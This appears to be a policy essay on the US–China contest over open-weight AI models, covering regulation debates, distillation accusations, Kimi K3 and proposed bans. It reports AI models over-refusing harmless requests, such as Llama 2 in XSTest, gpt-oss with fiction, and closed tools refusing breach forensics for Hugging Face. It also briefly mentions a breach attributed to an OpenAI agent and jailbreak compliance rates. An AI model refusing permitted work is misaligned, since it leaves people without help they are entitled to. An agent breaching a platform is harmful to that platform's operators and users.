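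That gives OpenAI and Anthropic a strong reason to keep their best models closed, regardless of the law. Companies that sell something else have less to lose. Nvidia sells chips, and Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers, so a popular free model can bring them business. Chinese labs have a further incentive, because many foreign companies that would not send their data to a server in China will run a Chinese model on their own machines. This is consistent with Casado's point that runners-up give their technology away to win users.

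The United States also depended heavily on one company. Meta's Llama models accounted for most of the American lead, and when Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, no other American company was ready to take Meta's place. Meta then reorganized its AI work around a new "superintelligence" lab. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, whose title repeats the misquoted version of Casado's figure, blames uncertainty about Meta's plans, along with the restrictive licenses and smaller sizes of American models.

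The complaint about licenses has some merit. Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use Llama, and required others to display the Llama name. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, and Alibaba has released most Qwen models on similarly permissive terms. But the contrast has weakened. OpenAI chose a permissive license for gpt-oss, while Moonshot chose a restrictive one for Kimi K3, as reported in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

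Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, may help explain how Chinese labs caught up so cheaply. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models this way, and they can more easily sue an American startup than a company in Beijing. This puts American developers at a legal disadvantage, but the restriction comes from private contracts, so deregulation would not remove it. Distillation may also help explain why Chinese models are good, but not why they are open, since a lab could distill a rival's model and keep the result closed.

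Business incentives and Meta's troubles explain the lag in American open models better than fear of regulation does, because they fit which companies released models and when. Fear may still have contributed, but a16z has not shown that it contributed much.

### Has safety tuning made American models worse?

Over-refusal was a real problem in early American open models. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. It refused far fewer without Meta's default instructions, a paragraph of text that any user could delete. Meta said that it substantially reduced false refusals in Llama 3. Llama 2 was also very popular at the time, so its refusals can't have put off that many developers.

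Safety tuning can also make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that reasoning models became worse at reasoning when they were given extra safety training after they had learned to reason. Training on blunt refusals did more damage than training on examples in which a model reasoned its way to a safe answer. This is good evidence that careless safety tuning weakens models, but it doesn't show how much capability American labs lose with their own methods.

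Comparisons between finished models show no obvious loss of capability from safety tuning. In the September 2025 CAISI tests described earlier, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model still beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every capability test. But that American model was closed, and the two countries' models differed in much more than safety tuning.

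OpenAI's gpt-oss is a more useful case because it is open and its developer took unusual care over safety. Altman postponed the release in July 2025 to allow more testing, pointing out that OpenAI could not take the weights back. The delay lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI had already filtered some material on biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. It then retrained its own copy to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. Even this version stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk, and it added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI had therefore carried out something close to NTIA's marginal-risk test before release.

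The reception of gpt-oss in August was mixed. Some users complained that the models refused harmless requests, especially for fiction, and wasted effort checking whether OpenAI's policies allowed an answer. Others found them weak on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis rated the larger version the best American open model, but behind the latest from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had many more parameters. Both versions had still become the most downloaded models in their size classes by May 2026, which suggests that over-refusal did not drive developers away in large numbers.

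Refusals probably matter less in open models than in closed ones, because users can retrain an open model to refuse less. Chinese models also refuse many questions, often about politics, and developers use them anyway.

The British and American government institutes that test AI models evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. It helped them develop cyberattacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Despite this willingness to help, it was still well behind the leading American models at such tasks.

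For the next version, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Its predecessor had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes a launch post that consisted mostly of benchmark gains but included a frank section on how the company had reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

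Removing data takes away knowledge and, unlike safety tuning, does not teach the model to refuse, so this case provides no evidence about over-refusal. The cut was also modest, and a model that scores 81% can still do a lot of hacking. A deeper cut might have damaged the model's ordinary programming. But if safety measures make a lab lose the race, this one should have set Moonshot back, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in the world a month after its weights came out.

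## What happened when Washington turned against Chinese open models?

People who agree that the United States is racing China over open models can still want opposite things from the government. a16z accepts that Chinese weights give China influence over American companies and that American weights are a strategic asset, but it doesn't want the restrictions these premises could justify. The first gives Washington a reason to stop American companies from using Chinese weights, and the second gives it a reason to stop American labs from publishing their own, since anyone in China can download them too.

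### "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

In March 2024, when American open models still led, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla challenged Marc Andreessen over releasing American weights openly. Khosla had posted in support of OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing, partly for keeping its work closed. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source." Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project, and described AI as part of a "tech economic war with China" that the United States had to win (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

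The accusation was accurate about the best models. In an interview published by Obvious, Khosla said he had been lobbying to ban the open-sourcing of state-of-the-art AI, a stance he called unusual for him because he otherwise supports open source. He also had money at stake, since his firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019 and a ban would have removed some of OpenAI's competitors.

Andreessen mocked the analogy between AI and the atomic bomb. If it held, he wrote, the labs would need security vetting, constant surveillance of their staff and armed guards. Instead they had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese," and he assumed that China was already downloading their research and code every night. He called the premise absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math," and said that companies of any size and open-source developers should be free to pursue AI. Khosla agreed that the labs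 needed better security, with government help, but did not change his mind about openness.

a16z was still making the argument about leaks two years later. In its summary of an April 2026 episode with Horowitz and colleagues, the firm called secrecy "a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. An engineer's nationality is not evidence of spying, though, and what has happened since 2024 counts against the nightly downloads. If Chinese labs already had Claude, they would hardly have needed to collect its answers through fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic accuses them of doing. Some secrets have probably leaked, but a lab that publishes its weights gives everything to everyone at once.

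Khosla's argument has weakened for a different reason. The best American open model now trails the best Chinese one, so Chinese labs would learn fairly little from it. The argument still applies to the strongest American closed models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see).

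David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's AI czar and still advised the White House, blamed American policy the next day. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted him saying the country was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Khosla blamed immigration policy instead, according to Constantin's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026).

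Sacks's complaint doesn't explain Kimi K3, because federal pre-approval was still only a proposal and can't have helped Moonshot catch up. The complaint is more reasonable as a warning, and a better example would have been the export controls that the administration briefly imposed on Anthropic in June. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a result. The Chinese company Zhipu launched its open model GLM-5.2 one day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the ban as proof that customers cannot rely on American models, according to The Next Web. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was giving companies more reason to adopt Chinese open models.

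This is better evidence than a16z has offered for its claim that government interference helps China. Government intervention actually took products away from customers, and a Chinese competitor used this in its marketing. But the products were closed, and the episode came a year and a half after China took the lead in open models, so it does not help explain why American companies released so few good ones.

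### What officials considered

On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese models the year before. They had considered:

- putting several Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them without a license;
- an official advisory about threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged companies from using their models;
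- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- rules against Chinese open models under the department's powers over supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four. But one of the most important, Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. Sacks claimed that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition." An anonymous source told Axios that these labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models, but an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness," according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against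 open models* (2026).

The same day, Martin Casado of a16z and Guillaume Verdon, posting as Beff Jezos, both said that Chinese models and open source were separate questions. In principle they are right, because Washington could ban every model from Moonshot and leave Meta's and Nvidia's alone. Accelerationists can therefore defend openness without defending China.

In practice the two questions are harder to separate, because most of the best open models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution later pointed out to Axios. In July 2026, a startup that wanted the most capable open model had to use a Chinese one. Officials were debating whether to allow that, and the distinction doesn't settle the matter.

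The administration drew its own distinction, based on how a lab had trained its model. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, but praised "legitimate" distillation as vital to open innovation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose conduct amounted to theft. Beijing rejected the allegations and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

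Officials could now act against Moonshot while supporting open models in general, but they had to show that the copying took place. Kratsios said the government had evidence. Skeptics pointed out that Fable 5 had been available for only a short time before Kimi K3 came out, and had been switched off for part of that time. An Entity List designation would also hurt American companies that relied on Moonshot, even though they had copied nothing.

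### The startups' letters and the open letter

Nearly 200 American startups wrote to Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 22 to oppose a broad ban on Chinese open models. They wrote through the Little Tech Association, a new group whose name uses a16z's term for startups. The signatories included Y Combinator, which funds young startups, and the privacy company Proton (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They argued that American leadership requires both strong American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide" (quoted in Homeland Security Today, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*).

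Harry Godfrey, who runs the association, said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from China and elsewhere, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). That probably overstates the threat if the ban covered only Chinese models, because developers have switched between open models quickly and had American ones to switch to. But a ban on use would be much harsher than losing access to future releases, because companies would have to remove models already built into their products and repeat any retraining on a substitute.

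Two days later a16z and 24 other organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organized by Nvidia. The signatories ask policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models." a16z had made very similar requests in April.

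The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." Once a developer releases the weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But the signatories think a ban is the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

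They also defend distillation as a widely used technique. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, and say targeted legal and commercial measures should address it. Kratsios had said something similar, so the disagreement was mostly about how broadly the government should respond.

The letter never names China, although a Chinese model prompted it. Because "open models" includes Chinese ones, the signatories could oppose a ban on Kimi K3 without saying anything in Moonshot's favor. They also did not have to repeat a16z's warnings about Chinese values and dependence on Chinese suppliers, which a supporter of the ban could have quoted against them.

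Many signatories had business reasons to sign. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many of the letter's backers want to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Google and OpenAI signed within days, which left Anthropic as the only leading American closed lab that had not.

Ben Horowitz's July 26 interview continued the theme of concentration. a16z's description of the episode with Horowitz and colleagues covers China's role but gives more prominence to AI monopolies and to what would happen if "a handful of frontier labs" dominated. In its summary of his April episode, the firm had been far more worried about China. It described DeepSeek as running "inside every major US company and university lab," which goes well beyond any adoption figures, and Beijing as gaining "cultural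 dominance" through its weights. Anyone who believed that would have a strong reason to support the restrictions Horowitz was opposing in July.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the critics on July 27. In a post on the company's website, he wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good."

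His argument against a ban starts from two fears. The greater is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, so banning them from using Chinese models would only protect companies like his own.

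Amodei wants three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Developers should also have to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for safety before release, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from startups and universities.

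The testing proposal has a gap, because Moonshot does not have to obey American law. Amodei concedes that effective testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese Communist Party's cooperation. He thinks this may be possible, since China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. If China refuses, Washington could either test only the models it has power over, which would burden American open developers but not Moonshot, or forbid American companies to use untested foreign models, which would be much the same ban that Amodei considers useless.

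Anthropic had proposed in June that the government be able to block the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Under such a rule, as with SB 1047, a neutral test could block more open releases than closed ones, because developers of open models can't monitor their users.

Mike Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt, that the package would amount to a ban. He objected that mandatory testing tends to turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He was harsher about the crackdown on distillation, arguing that if testing catches dangerous models however a lab made them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors.

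The objection about cost is partly valid, although Amodei's exemptions would cover most small developers. The objection about distillation doesn't address Amodei's stated reason for the crackdown, which is to slow the Chinese government's progress. Testing would not do that. But Masnick is right that Anthropic would profit and that Chinese open models would probably get worse or more expensive to make.

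Amodei also doubts the open letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. His doubts are strongest in biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense would take years. Masnick replied that open-source software has historically been safer because more people find and fix its flaws. That argument is weaker for AI models, because people who want a dangerous version can keep it after the developer publishes a safer one.

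The defenders had a good example from cybersecurity that same month. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* attributed a breach at the open-model platform Hugging Face to an OpenAI agent. American closed tools refused to analyze the attacker's code, so Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for the forensic work, reviewing more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web. Refusals clearly drove Hugging Face from an American model to a Chinese one, but the case is rather unusual because analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one. Closed labs could solve much of the problem by giving verified security teams fuller access.

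Sacks continued his attack in August, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) countered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### From the August exemption to the November disclosure plan

In August, the White House exempted open-weight models from a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit advanced models for cybersecurity review. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

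The exemption spared open developers little, since the reviews were voluntary. Its main drawback is that the government will not routinely examine open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. The risk may be small while open models trail closed ones, because reviewers will already have seen closed models of similar ability. But officials learn less from those reviews about what people can do with a model once they have removed its safeguards.

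The exemption also left the question of Chinese models unresolved. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios the exemption could even give Chinese companies a "boost." By then the administration reportedly favored targeted bans on particular models over a blanket ban.

Some in Congress wanted to start with the government's own purchases. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to Lutnick on July 29 that global customers should build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies." That is very close to a16z's theory of influence, but Cotton proposed banning all federal contractors from using Chinese models, as well as supporting an American open ecosystem.

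By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). But the Senate's draft defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, or models substantially derived from theirs. If Congress passes it in that form, the department could not use R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of DeepSeek R1. A House bill introduced on October 1 would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models.

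In November the administration issued rules restricting China's remote access to advanced American computing chips, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. Amodei had put action on chips first among his measures.

The Trump administration was considering a milder measure for the models themselves. The Treasury Department and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, was one likely target. It replied that it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones through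 approved providers in the United States.

Disclosure would help customers, who often can't tell which model a product is built on. The rule would be easy to follow, because a company knows which model it started from. But a bare label would treat a company that sends data to Moonshot's servers the same as one that runs a retrained Qwen on its own servers, although the risks are very different. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea and said some risks remain even when a company runs the model itself.

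The plan would fit a16z's principle that government should regulate the use of AI and not its development, but it would also embarrass startups for using the cheap models they depend on. Neither a16z nor Verdon appears to have commented on it. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have decided whether to proceed. The government might also have to disclose its own use of a Chinese model. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.
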